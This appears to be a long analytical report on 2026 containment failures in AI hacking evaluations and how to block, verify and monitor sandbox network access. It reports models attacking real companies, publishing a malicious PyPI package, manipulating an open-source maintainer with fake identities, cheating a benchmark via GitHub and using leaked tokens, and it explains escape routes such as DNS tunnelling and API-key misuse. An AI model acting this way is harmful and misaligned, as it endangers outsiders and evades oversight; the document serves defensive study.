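Irregular has given two reasons for its reticence. It told The Record in August that its investigation was still going on, and it said in the post-mortem that it timed publication out of respect for its customers' own disclosures. The second reason is partly understandable, since a vendor probably cannot announce a client's incident before the client does. But it does not explain the missing total, which Irregular could have published without naming anyone.

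The timing also casts doubt on the post-mortem. Its summary says that Irregular waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google said nothing publicly until five weeks after the post-mortem came out. According to The Business Times, Irregular confirmed in September that it had told the affected labs about the breaches in late July, so it already knew about Google when it published. Further down, the post refers more accurately to "some of the relevant parties". A reader who relied on the summary in August would have concluded that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected.

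By November, Irregular had clarified little of this. Bloomberg noted that Lahav had disclosed few technical details about what went wrong, and that his 11,000-word blog post in August was about the future of AI security instead.

### Anthropic's second look at its models

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models' task was to attack targets. According to the prompt, they were in a simulation without internet access, and their written reasoning was mostly consistent with believing this. On this view, the models had behaved more or less reasonably given false information.

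By September, Anthropic had largely abandoned that view. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now sees two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, where a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

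The change of view rests partly on resampling experiments, in which Anthropic restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, edited the evidence it saw and watched whether it acted differently. Clearer signs of the real internet mostly did not stop Mythos 5, as they should have if it had attacked only because it thought it was in a simulation. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

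Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the right name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear statement of scope in the original prompt might therefore have prevented some of the damage. These findings are also hard to reconcile with Irregular's explanation that the models mainly "believed they were in simulated environments". The runs took place in the scenario that Irregular's post-mortem discusses most.

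The research model looked best in July because it stopped on its own. But it kept attacking in most of the resampled attempts, and Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

That result is a reason for caution about Google's account. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google did not regard the episode as a sign of Gemini acting against its training, and said it had not needed to make the matter public because its safety checks had worked as intended. Stopping three times out of three is better than what Opus 4.7 did, but Google does not appear to have published any reruns that would show how reliably Gemini stops. Google's account may hold up as a defence of the model, but it fails as a defence of the containment because Gemini had already got into three companies before it stopped.

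Newer Claude models do better, but not well enough to be relied on for containment. In a simulated hacking test modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside a simulation.

Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if Irregular's network had isolated the environments as intended. But its September assessment undermines the idea that a model's own judgement will protect outsiders when isolation fails. The assessment is more credible than most company statements because it finds fault with Anthropic's own models, when blaming only the supplier's network would have been more comfortable. It is still Anthropic's account of its own models, and METR has since agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

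### Four labs, one vendor

The four labs' cases are closer to a single failure at a shared vendor than to four separate containment failures. Irregular built the scenarios, ran the machines and left the connection open, so a fifth lab that sent a model through the same tests in those months would have run the same risk. When Google was named in September, the public learned more about who Irregular's customers were than about how Google contains its models. Similarly, a lab that has reported no such incident may just use another vendor, so the lack of a report does not show that it is more careful.

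The containment failures affecting Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google are one piece of evidence about Irregular, the vendor all four used. They also suggest that none of the labs checked Irregular's containment closely, since none appears to have discovered the open connection before Anthropic's review in July. This apparent lack of scrutiny is not four separate findings either, because Irregular may have given all four labs the same mistaken assurance. Only Anthropic has spelled out which checks it could have made and did not. It is not public whether OpenAI, Meta or Google ever tested Irregular's isolation or had a contractual right to.

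Irregular's closeness to the labs has been a selling point, but it may also have added to the risk. When Irregular raised $80 million, Bloomberg reported that its investor Sequoia praised the "unprecedented access" the company gained by working inside frontier labs. If several customers want results within two or three days, the same engineers, using the same setup, face the time pressure that Lahav blamed.

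The labs benefited from sharing a vendor because Anthropic's review led to a repair that covered every lab using the faulty environment, and Irregular could alert the others within days. With four separate vendors, each lab would have had to find its own open connection. However, the incidents at Irregular are poor evidence of how carefully each lab contains its models, and the tests that labs run on their own machines or with other evaluators are more informative.

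## Blocking outbound network traffic by default

Irregular's test machines reached the internet because their connection was open by default and nobody had closed it. Under default-deny egress, a machine can contact no outside destination until someone adds it to the machine's allowlist. The technique is old and mostly routine network engineering. Deciding what to allow is harder, and evaluators disagree about how much of the internet a realistic hacking test needs.

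### From packets to allowlists

Data leaves a computer in small packets. Each packet carries the numerical address of its destination and a port number, which roughly indicates the kind of service it is meant for (443 is the usual port for encrypted web traffic). A firewall on the route checks the packet against a list of rules and either passes it on or discards it. The list needs a final rule for packets that match none of the others. On a home or office network, that rule usually lets outgoing packets through. Under default-deny, it discards them, and the rules above it are the allowlist.

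The firewall needs to be outside the machine whose traffic it filters. A model in a hacking test often has administrator rights on its machine, and an administrator can switch off any firewall running there.

Blocking only incoming traffic is not enough, because a program inside the test can open an outgoing connection to a public tunnelling service, which then passes strangers' requests back along the same connection. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this with a server that held attack code during a UK AISI test in July 2026. The setup did not work, but a default-deny rule on outgoing traffic would have stopped the model at the first step.

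People and programs mostly use names such as github.com, which the Domain Name System (DNS) translates into numerical addresses. This complicates firewall rules because websites change their addresses and often share them with many unrelated sites, so a rule that allows one site's address may let others through. DNS lookups can also carry messages. When a machine looks up an unfamiliar name, its name server passes the query along until it reaches a server that the name's owner controls. A model could hide data in the name and read the reply. The cryptographer Green (2026) writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS to reach a remote chatbot. An operator can close this route by giving the test its own name server, which answers queries for listed names and forwards no other queries.

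Many operators add a proxy, a program that makes connections on the test machine's behalf. The firewall lets the machine contact only the proxy, and the proxy checks the name of each requested site against the allowlist. This largely solves the problem of shared addresses. But most web traffic is encrypted, so unless the operator does the extra work of decrypting it, the proxy can identify the site but not what the machine does there. An allowlist entry for github.com then lets the machine download a tool, but also post a message or propose a change to someone else's code.

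The test also has to stay connected to the model at the lab. If the harness runs on a separate computer and passes commands into the sandbox, the sandbox needs no outside connection. If the harness runs inside the sandbox, the allowlist needs an entry for the lab's API.

An API normally requires a key, a secret string that identifies the customer. Finding credentials is often part of the exercise, so a model may well find a key stored on its machine. It could then call the API without the harness logging the requests. Some labs' APIs also offer web search that runs on the lab's servers, which would let a model on an otherwise sealed machine read the internet. Operators can avoid this by keeping the key on a small gateway outside the sandbox. The gateway accepts only ordinary calls to the model under test, adds the key and forwards them to the lab.

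### A small example

Suppose a vendor gives the model a machine at 10.0.1.5 and builds a simulated company at addresses beginning with 10.0.2. A gateway at 10.0.3.1 holds the API key. The firewall needs three rules:

1. Allow packets from 10.0.1.5 to any address beginning with 10.0.2.
2. Allow packets from 10.0.1.5 to 10.0.3.1 on port 443.
3. Discard everything else.

The environment has its own name server, which knows the simulated company's names and no others.

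Suppose the made-up company shares its name with a real one, as happened at Irregular. When the model looks up the name, the internal server returns an address inside the simulation. If the model instead tries the real site's numerical address, the firewall discards the packet because it matches neither of the "allow" rules, and the command hangs until it times out.

Then the vendor notices that the model keeps failing because it cannot install a Python library, and decides to provide a source of packages. Some ways of doing this give the model access to far more of the internet than others.

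| Source of packages | What the model's commands can contact | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | The simulated company and the API gateway | Attacking the simulation; calling the model under test |
| A snapshot of chosen packages, copied in before the run | The same, plus a file server inside the test | Installing whatever the vendor copied |
| A live mirror, which fetches packages from a public registry on request | The same, plus the mirror | Installing any public package; reaching the internet if the model takes over the mirror |
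| The public registry itself | The same, plus the registry's own servers | Installing any public package; publishing one, if the entry covers the upload address |
| The registry and GitHub | The same, plus a site where anyone can host code | Reading public code, including answers to published tests; with an account, writing to other people's projects |

The snapshot adds very little to what the model can reach, but someone has to guess which packages the model will need, and a bad guess can make it look weaker than it is. A live mirror avoids the guessing by connecting the model to a machine that has internet access.

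Direct access to the registry is the easiest to set up, but its safety depends on how narrow the allowlist entry is. PyPI takes uploads at a separate address, so allowing only the download addresses would keep a model from publishing there, but allowing everything ending in pypi.org would not. Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI from a machine with no such restriction.

### What Anthropic asks of evaluators

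Anthropic's default for outside testers is a sandbox that connects only to the model's own API, as in the version of this example with no package source. Anthropic also wants evaluators to keep the API keys outside the sandbox.

Read strictly, the clause rules out both a live package mirror and a name server that forwards queries, because each is an outside connection. An evaluator who wanted either would have to use Anthropic's exception for tests that need the internet. A package snapshot would not need the exception. But Anthropic mentions neither mirrors nor name lookup, so an evaluator could believe in good faith that a sandbox with a package mirror has "no internet access". Anthropic could resolve the ambiguity by adding a sentence on each.

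### Who blocks outgoing traffic

Anthropic makes the firmest claim to use default-deny, but for its own computers. It lists "setting our computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default" among the results of the security drive it began in April 2026. Presumably some of the clusters had not done so before. The claim is self-reported, and Anthropic does not describe the exceptions.

While Anthropic was closing its own network to outbound traffic, its models were attacking outside companies from Irregular's network. Anthropic writes that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence for evaluations, the configuration of the environment. It has since moved its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation. Anthropic also reviewed internal transcripts and found misconfigurations. In tests that used its sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the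 boundary to reach outside resources.

Irregular says it is putting "new and robust protocols" in place. It has since tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. The "Testing Configuration" section of its public assessment describes three sets of challenges and does not mention network access. Such omissions were normal before the failures, but this one is harder to excuse because Irregular's open network caused those failures. OpenAI may have received the details privately.

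Meta's and Google's disclosed cases also took place on Irregular's network, so they do not show what either company requires of other evaluators or does on its own machines.

#### Frontier Security's allowlist

Frontier Security, an American testing company, had an allowlist, but it included GitHub, which let a model cheat on a test. In the summer of 2026 the company ran Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, on hacking challenges built with Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software. According to *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026), the list was for package maintenance and also covered sites such as PyPI and the package servers of Debian, a version of Linux. Kimi checked what it could reach, found that github.com was available although most sites were not, downloaded the benchmark's public repository and read the solution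 from the disk.

Frontier had expected the evaluation to prevent outside access, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark*, reports that Frontier believed it was using Inspect's default configuration, while AISI blamed specific configuration choices. Callahan's article may be machine-written, so its details may be unreliable. It says that Inspect's optional sandbox restricts internet access unless the user changes the setting. If so, AISI's explanation is more convincing, because someone must have chosen to allow access to the package sites.

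ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* classifies the case as a failure of egress control and of the benchmark, not of containment. That fairly describes the harm, since Kimi only read public files. But the same entry could have let a more aggressive model do much worse, because people also use GitHub to submit changes to widely used software.

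According to The Next Web (2026), Frontier afterwards advised blocking network access by default and allowing only a minimum of connections. Its own sandbox already blocked most of the web, so the helpful part of this advice would have been to keep the allowed connections to a minimum. Moonshot has made Kimi's weights public, so evaluators can run the model without Moonshot's involvement. The case is therefore evidence about evaluators' habits, but little evidence about what labs demand of them.

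### The open connection at UK AISI

UK AISI chose to leave internet access enabled when it compared an existing cyber range (a simulated network for hacking tests) with a new one between 25 and 28 July 2026. It tested seven models in 122 runs, with the developers' cyber classifiers off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of those runs.

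Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. On these figures, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models took none of the actions in their combined 44 runs. These rates are only rough because the runs were not independent. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

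In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files through a file-transfer service, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run them. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

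Besides attempting the tunnel, GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a GitHub login token that another lab's agent had left in public. According to OpenAI, it used the token to investigate a possible way into the simulated network, and registered accounts with outside DNS and tunnelling providers.

These models reached the internet from AISI's test machines through a connection that AISI had opened so that agents could download tools. They did not defeat any barrier, so this was not a sandbox escape, and they did not try to break into AISI's internal systems. AISI had judged the risk of this connection acceptable for earlier models, but admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

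The instructions were also poor. OpenAI writes that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but did not cover how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Better prompts alone would probably not have prevented the behaviour.

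An allowlist would have helped only partly. It would have blocked the file-transfer service, the tunnelling and DNS providers, and Tor, an anonymity network that Mythos 5 used to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. But the worst sequence took place on GitHub, and a list written for downloading tools might well have included GitHub because it hosts many hacking tools. Creating a GitHub account normally requires an email address from another service, which the list would have blocked, but a model that found someone's login token, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, could skip creating an account.

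AISI's cyber tests, in which agents were instructed to attack, used to allow internet access by default. AISI now says that evaluators must actively justify it. It is building more selective network controls into its cyber ranges, and says that all its other evaluations already had such controls.

AISI also describes open internet access and disabled classifiers as "common practice in frontier AI evaluations". AISI has an interest in saying so, because the practice looks less careless if everyone followed it. But it is also well placed to know, because it works with several labs and other evaluators. If AISI is right, default-deny was far from standard in hacking tests in mid-2026, and the best evidence for this is an evaluator's own admission. None of these cases involves METR, Apollo Research or CAISI, whose network rules may be stricter.

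### The dispute over internet access

A lab commissions a hacking test to find out what a criminal could do with its model. Criminals use the internet to download tools, read about newly discovered flaws, search for leaked passwords and rent servers to attack from. If the model fails a test that blocks this access, the evaluator cannot easily tell whether it lacked the skill or only the tools. Irregular argues that without controlled access "threat scenarios lose fidelity" and the test becomes less useful for reducing the risk of misuse after release.

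Underestimating a model could do great harm, because a lab that trusts a low score may release the model with weak protections, which would benefit every attacker who uses it afterwards. An open test exposes outsiders to only a limited number of runs, which the evaluator can record and stop. AISI could add that its open test was the first time it had seen a model target real people with this kind of deception unprompted, which it calls "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover".

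That last argument is weaker than it sounds. AISI writes of surfacing such behaviour "in a controlled evaluation", but the open-source maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to manipulate had not agreed to take part in one. The value of discovering a danger does not by itself justify exposing strangers to it, particularly if the danger could have been discovered another way.

Evaluators can meet some of their needs without an open internet connection. AISI opened the connection partly so that agents could fetch tools, but a package snapshot or mirror provides most tools without access to the rest of the internet. Evaluators can also install real software inside a closed network, so a realistic target does not by itself require an open connection. The case for access is much stronger when the test involves finding something that exists only online, such as an employee's leaked password.

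An evaluator who gives a model internet access to avoid underestimating it may overestimate it instead. Kimi's correct answer came from GitHub, and would have counted as hacking skill if nobody had checked how the model got it. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Another reply is to simulate the outside world. An evaluator can build imitation versions of GitHub, a package registry and an email service inside the closed network, and let the model attack those. AISI went further in September, when it gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available by accident. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that other models generated the result of every command and that the test touched no real networks.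 AISI found that Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The test produced behaviour close to what AISI had discovered by accident in July, without putting anyone outside at risk.

Anthropic used the same method on a model it had deliberately trained in 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating. In tests based partly on the AISI incident, the model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. Simulation made these tests possible, because giving such a model a live connection would have been indefensible.

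However, simulation does not fully replace the open test. When another model makes up the output of each command, the evaluator learns what the model under test is willing to try, but not whether its attack would have worked on a real computer, which is the main question in a capability test. Imitation services that run real software are better for testing this, but they take work to build and cover only the parts of the internet that their builders thought to include. A model may also notice that it is in a simulation and behave differently.

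The remaining option is to allow access where the evaluator can stop a run that goes out of bounds. Both Anthropic's exception and AISI's live monitoring rely on this. Timing is critical because a model can publish a package or send a message with one command, and an alert afterwards leaves the evaluator to clean up. Anthropic's new internal classifier is supposed to block a flagged command before it runs. Irregular's point that a hacking test is full of legitimate attacks is especially relevant here, because on an open network the monitor has to tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

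The two sides are closer than they appear. Irregular defends "controlled" access, "at times", and AISI no longer uses open access as the default for its cyber tests. Few evaluators would now defend an unrestricted connection for every hacking test. The remaining dispute is over how good the simulated services and the monitoring have to be. Until that is settled, the better default seems to be keeping tests closed unless a scenario needs a specific connection. Realism is a reason to make exceptions for some tests, but not to let an agent that needs a Python library also email strangers.

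### What blocking cannot do

A default-deny rule limits where traffic can go, but each permitted destination relies on software that may have flaws. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that one of its internal evaluations had allowed network access only to a package proxy, and that its models had still reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the proxy.

This problem grows as models improve. In Irregular's assessment, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges against real, current software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It discovered several previously unknown flaws, including one that let it run its own code on a widely used database server. Mirrors, proxies and gateways are also software, so they could have similar flaws. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so a small,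 well-maintained gateway may remain secure for some time. Giving a model access to a large, general-purpose package server is riskier.

An egress rule also does not protect the evaluator's own systems. AISI used separate virtual machines to keep its agents off its internal network, which is a different control from an internet-facing firewall. A sandboxed model can still learn a good deal about its surroundings. In April 2026, AISI described an agent that, from within a sandbox on its research platform, identified the institute and one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

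And a rule on paper does nothing if the firewall is not applying it.

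## Checking that a test environment is sealed

A vendor that has configured rules to block outgoing traffic has verified the block only once someone has tried to send traffic out of the finished environment and failed. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew that the connection in Irregular's tests was open, although a single request to a public website from inside the environment would probably have revealed it.

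A test environment can behave differently from its intended settings for ordinary reasons. An engineer might write a rule but forget to load it, or apply it to the wrong machines. Someone might open a connection to fix a fault and never close it. The firewall might work correctly, but some traffic bypasses it. Someone who reads only the intended settings could miss all of these mistakes.

### A verification sequence

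The steps are ordinary network security. For a hacking test at a vendor, they would go roughly like this:

1. Review the configuration against a written statement of what the test environment should be able to reach.
2. Attempt outbound connections from inside the environment, by every route and from every machine that the model could control.
3. Compare the results with the network logs.
4. Repeat the attempts after any change.
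5. Keep a dated record of the settings, the attempts and the results.

The review needs a written statement because the lab and the vendor may have different ideas about the test, as Anthropic and Irregular perhaps did. Reviewers can also check the environment against the prompt. In Anthropic's runs, comparing the prompt's claim of no internet access with the result of a connection attempt would have revealed the contradiction.

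Attempting connections only from the model's own machine can miss a route to the internet. In the small environment from the discussion of allowlists, the model's machine is at 10.0.1.5 and a simulated company uses addresses beginning with 10.0.2. Suppose the company's database server has a second network connection, which the vendor's staff use for maintenance and which bypasses the firewall. An engineer who logs in to 10.0.1.5 and requests a public website gets no answer, and the firewall rules are all correct. But the exercise asks the model to break into the database server, and from there it can use the second connection. The engineer would find this gap only by also requesting a website from the database server.

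To test every route, the engineer should try web requests and DNS lookups over both IPv4 and IPv6, since it is easy to write rules for one and forget the other. The engineer should also test whether each permitted gateway forwards anything it should refuse.

A failed request doesn't prove that the environment is sealed, because the website may be down or the machine may lack the right program. The engineer can rule this out by first contacting a permitted destination. The engineer can also send some requests to an outside server they control and check whether they arrive, because a message can get out even when no reply comes back. The firewall's log should contain a refusal for every blocked attempt. If an attempt is missing from the log, the traffic may have gone around the firewall, and the engineer needs to find out where it went.

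A passed check applies only to the environment as it was at the time. In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published voluntary practices for incidents in training and evaluation. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies ask operators to confirm that allowlists, logging, monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident. They also suggest replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.

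An incident is one reason to repeat the checks, and setting up a new machine is another. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. New machines carry nothing over from earlier runs, but a setting may be missed each time one is built. A vendor that builds them automatically can add the connection test to the same script and block the run if the test fails.

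The sequence checks whether an environment matches its design, so it cannot catch a bad design. UK AISI's cyber range would have passed in July, because AISI had opened the connection on purpose. OpenAI's package proxy would probably have passed too, because the flaw its models exploited was unknown at the time. Somebody has to attack the barrier to find a flaw like that.

### Who can do the checking

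| Step | Vendor | Lab | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the configuration | Yes | If the vendor shares it | If the vendor shares it |
| Attempt connections | From every machine | From machines the vendor lets it use | From machines the vendor lets it use |
| Compare with network logs | Yes | If the vendor shares them | If the vendor shares them |
| Repeat after changes | Yes | If the vendor reports changes | Only while the audit lasts |
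| Keep a dated record | Yes | Can hold a copy | Can inspect it |
| Likely to miss | Errors in its own assumptions | Machines and changes it does not know about | Changes made after the audit |

The vendor can do every step itself, but then the engineers who believe the environment is closed also decide which routes to try. Irregular says it is setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. This should help, although the team will presumably answer to the same management and work to the same customer deadlines.

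With the vendor's agreement, a lab could check an environment for internet access without seeing the vendor's settings. It could begin each evaluation with a short script that requests a web address the lab owns. If the request arrives, the environment is open to the internet. The script would miss a back door on a target machine that it could not enter. Anthropic promised in July to do "more rigorous assurance work" with its vendors, but did not say whether this would include running its own tests on their networks.

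An outside auditor's findings depend mostly on access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version of that report. Reviewers who have only a report can question a company's reasoning, but they can't test whether a network described as sealed actually is.

Six METR employees have since gained much more access, broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may be able to examine how Anthropic checks its own sandboxes, but checking a vendor's machines would also require the vendor's permission.

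### Anthropic's checks before a run

Among other practices, Anthropic asks its outside testers to do three things before a run: verify the configuration, have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, and confirm that the task has a solution.

A tester could read the clause on configuration as a request to look over the settings, which is only the start of a proper check. Anthropic could add the better phrase from its July post, "validation of all internet access paths", to the practices. The clause also calls for verification before each evaluation, but one evaluation can consist of thousands of runs on separate machines.

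To find weaknesses, the model first studies the sandbox's configuration, and then the tester instructs it to try to get out. The instructions should tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic wants close human supervision throughout, no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox around the first. The connection test has to come first, because otherwise the tester might tell a model to escape from an environment that is already open.

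The American agencies also recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them. They would limit AI attacks to cases where an action outside the agreed scope "could not result in harm to critical systems".

Anthropic does not explain why it uses the model under test, but the reason is presumably that a new model may find flaws that older models and human engineers missed. Anthropic says it has used its own models this way on its training and evaluation sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview.

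Anthropic also wants this testing to go on "at length", because evaluations can involve hundreds or thousands of runs. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular flaw in each run, and the runs are independent, it has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of finding the flaw at least once in 1,000 runs. Ten trial runs would miss it 99% of the time. A model that is trying to escape should find flaws more often than one that is busy with another task, so these sessions are more informative than ordinary trial runs. But if the model finds no flaws, that may only be because it did not try very hard.

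A person or a script can confirm that a task is solvable by working through the intended solution. Doing this with the network closed also shows that the task does not need the internet, so nobody has to open a connection later to make it work. Anthropic asks only that the task be solvable "in principle", but a target that works during this check may be offline when a later run starts. Quickly checking that the target responds at the start of each run would more directly address the problem that led Opus 4.7 and the research model to look elsewhere.

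### Rechecking fictional names

In its post-mortem, Irregular recommends checking before each run whether a fictional company's name now matches a real one, because people constantly register new domains. A program can run this check in seconds, so there is little reason to skip it.

Site names don't have to match exactly to cause a problem. Irregular says that one model went to a different site with a somewhat similar name and found login details that someone had posted publicly. A list of similar names could be very long, so a vendor would have to limit how many it checks.

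The vendor also has to check whether the model could register any unused name that appears in the environment. A document in Mythos 5's fictional environment told new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. The model identified the name as available and published a malicious package under it on PyPI. A search for clashes would have cleared the name because nobody owned it.

A vendor has two fairly cheap ways to keep a scenario's domain name out of other people's hands. It can register the domain and keep it for as long as it uses the scenario, or it can use an ending such as .test, which is reserved so that nobody can register it. However, reserved endings look artificial, and a model that notices one may behave differently. Name checks make an accident less likely if the network block fails, but they are a poor reason to test the block less carefully.

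### What labs and evaluators have found

In August, Anthropic listed "processes for verifying that a sandbox is sealed where intended" among the layers of defence it had needed, which comes close to admitting that it had no adequate process for this.

It reviewed its own sandboxes after the fact, using automated monitors to search transcripts of recent internal evaluations of pre-release models in hacking and other subjects. The monitors found the misconfigurations already mentioned, but no compromise of outside systems.

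This is encouraging about harm but less so about isolation, because a search of transcripts can only find openings that a model used or noticed. It will miss an opening that no model tried, and the next model may try it. The misconfigurations also suggest that the problem at Irregular was not limited to one careless vendor, since a large lab had some too, even after a recent security drive.

At the end of August, METR (2026) wrote that a similar search, an initial scan of its evaluations, had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It promised a more detailed update. Like Anthropic's review, the scan is better evidence of whether harm occurred than of whether the environments were closed. In the same post, METR described a separate security problem in which attackers tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by accident. The attackers failed, and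 the traffic was incoming, but the incident shows that a careful evaluator can also have an opening it did not intend.

*How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, from Singapore's AI safety institute, advises testers to make sure that an environment is "sufficiently isolated" to avoid unexpected effects on live systems. This advice concerns complete AI systems, which may connect to outside tools and services, and each of those connections also needs to be checked.

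### A record of every run

Anthropic had to infer which runs had reached the internet from what its models had done. Its first review covered 141,006 runs and missed the January incident. Finding all four incidents took a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. With a reliable record of each run's network access, Anthropic could have started with the runs that had an open connection.

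The commentary in SC Media proposes such a record. For each run, the evaluator would write down:

- the version of the environment or harness
- the network-access policy actually in effect
- the list or range of targets
- the model and its safeguard settings
- whether the run shared infrastructure with other customers
- the date
- a reference to the stored evidence

Evaluators may already keep much of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code and the relevant settings, and to retain full logs, so that others can interpret and reproduce the results. They might only need to add a field for the network policy.

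That field is only useful if it comes from a test. A vendor that copied in its intended setting would have written "no internet access" for every run that went wrong. SC Media asks for the "effective" policy, and the surest way to establish that is to attach the results of the connection attempts.

SC Media also wants two contract terms that depend on these records. The first would require the vendor to notify a customer about a serious defect in any configuration or shared service that the customer's runs had used, even if the defect was found in someone else's test. SC Media says many existing clauses apply only when something goes wrong in the customer's own engagement. The second would give the customer the right to have past runs checked against the faulty configuration.

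Both terms would have been useful to Irregular's customers. Irregular's public account centres on one scenario, but a customer with a right to have its runs traced could have found out whether the open connection affected its other tests, without relying on a blog post.

This kind of contract had some support before the failures became public. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, more than 400 participants discussed AI incidents in general. The resulting report identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' duties, and stressed detailed records of infrastructure and third-party dependencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

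Vendors have reasons to resist keeping detailed logs. Logs are expensive to store, and a precise record of a faulty configuration could help someone who sues over it. National Law Review predicts that the agencies' new definitions of AI incidents will shape contracts and litigation, and advises companies to reconcile preserving evidence with their privacy and retention rules. A vendor also cannot hand over other customers' details, but SC Media points out that it does not need to, because it only has to know which configuration each run used.

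### Fitting the checks into two or three days

A long list of checks would be hard to fit into Irregular's usual two or three days. It could add to the time pressure that the company's chief executive partly blamed for the open connection, or encourage engineers to treat the checks as a formality. But most of the checks do not require the new model, so a vendor can review the configuration, try the connections, check the names and work through the solutions before the lab grants access.

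The checks that belong at the start of each run take little time if a program does them. If the connection test takes one minute, it would have added less than 0.2% to any of Anthropic's seven runs, which each involved at least about ten hours of active work.

Having the new model search for weaknesses takes far more resources, because it needs the model and human supervisors during those two or three days. The vendor could do most of the searching earlier with the best model already available, then hold a shorter session with the new one. This would save time but might miss flaws that only the new model can find. The vendor could also give the lab a copy of the sandbox and let the lab's model search it before the outside test begins.

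It is harder to deal with a check that fails on the second day of a test. Someone has to stop the test, and the lab then has to wait or accept a less thorough evaluation that may underestimate the model. The American agencies want operators to start or resume only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, though a single assessment can cover several runs. The lab should take part in that decision when the test is external, because it controls the release date and can give the vendor another day. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found suspicious transcripts, and did not announce until 31 August that the external ones had resumed.

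## Detecting a containment failure and notifying those affected

How soon outsiders learn that a model has attacked them depends largely on how closely labs and evaluators watch their tests. At Irregular, models used an open internet connection for about half a year before anyone noticed, but most notices to those affected went out within days of the discovery.

### Watching a run, a network or a transcript

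In real-time monitoring, a program checks each command the model proposes against what the exercise permits, and the harness runs only the commands that pass. The program can follow fixed rules, such as a list of permitted addresses, or it can be another AI model. Anthropic accepts either kind from its outside testers, provided that the monitor covers the model's thinking, actions and network activity. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier for its own evaluations that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its sandbox, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access. If so, the classifier blocks the command, ends the task and alerts a person.

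If a monitor like this had alerted someone when Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet, they could have stopped it before it did any harm. According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, the model reached the internet at about its 30th action and had decided to upload a malicious package by about its 70th. It didn't publish the package until around its 1,400th action, because it spent most of the time in between looking for an email address or phone number to register with.

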